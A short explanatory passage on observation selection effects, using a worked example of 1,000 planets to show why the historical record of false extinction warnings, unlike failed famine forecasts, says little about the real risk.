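Tegmark and Bostrom's point about the Earth also complicates the record of warnings about human extinction. If the inhabitants of 1,000 planets each receive five such warnings, and each warning has a 10% chance of coming true, about 590 planets survive all five. If the chance is 50%, about 31 do. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet will find that all five warnings were false alarms. Philosophers disagree about how much the historians can learn from their own existence. But the historians can't treat this record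 like a record of failed famine forecasts, because a famine leaves survivors who can record it.
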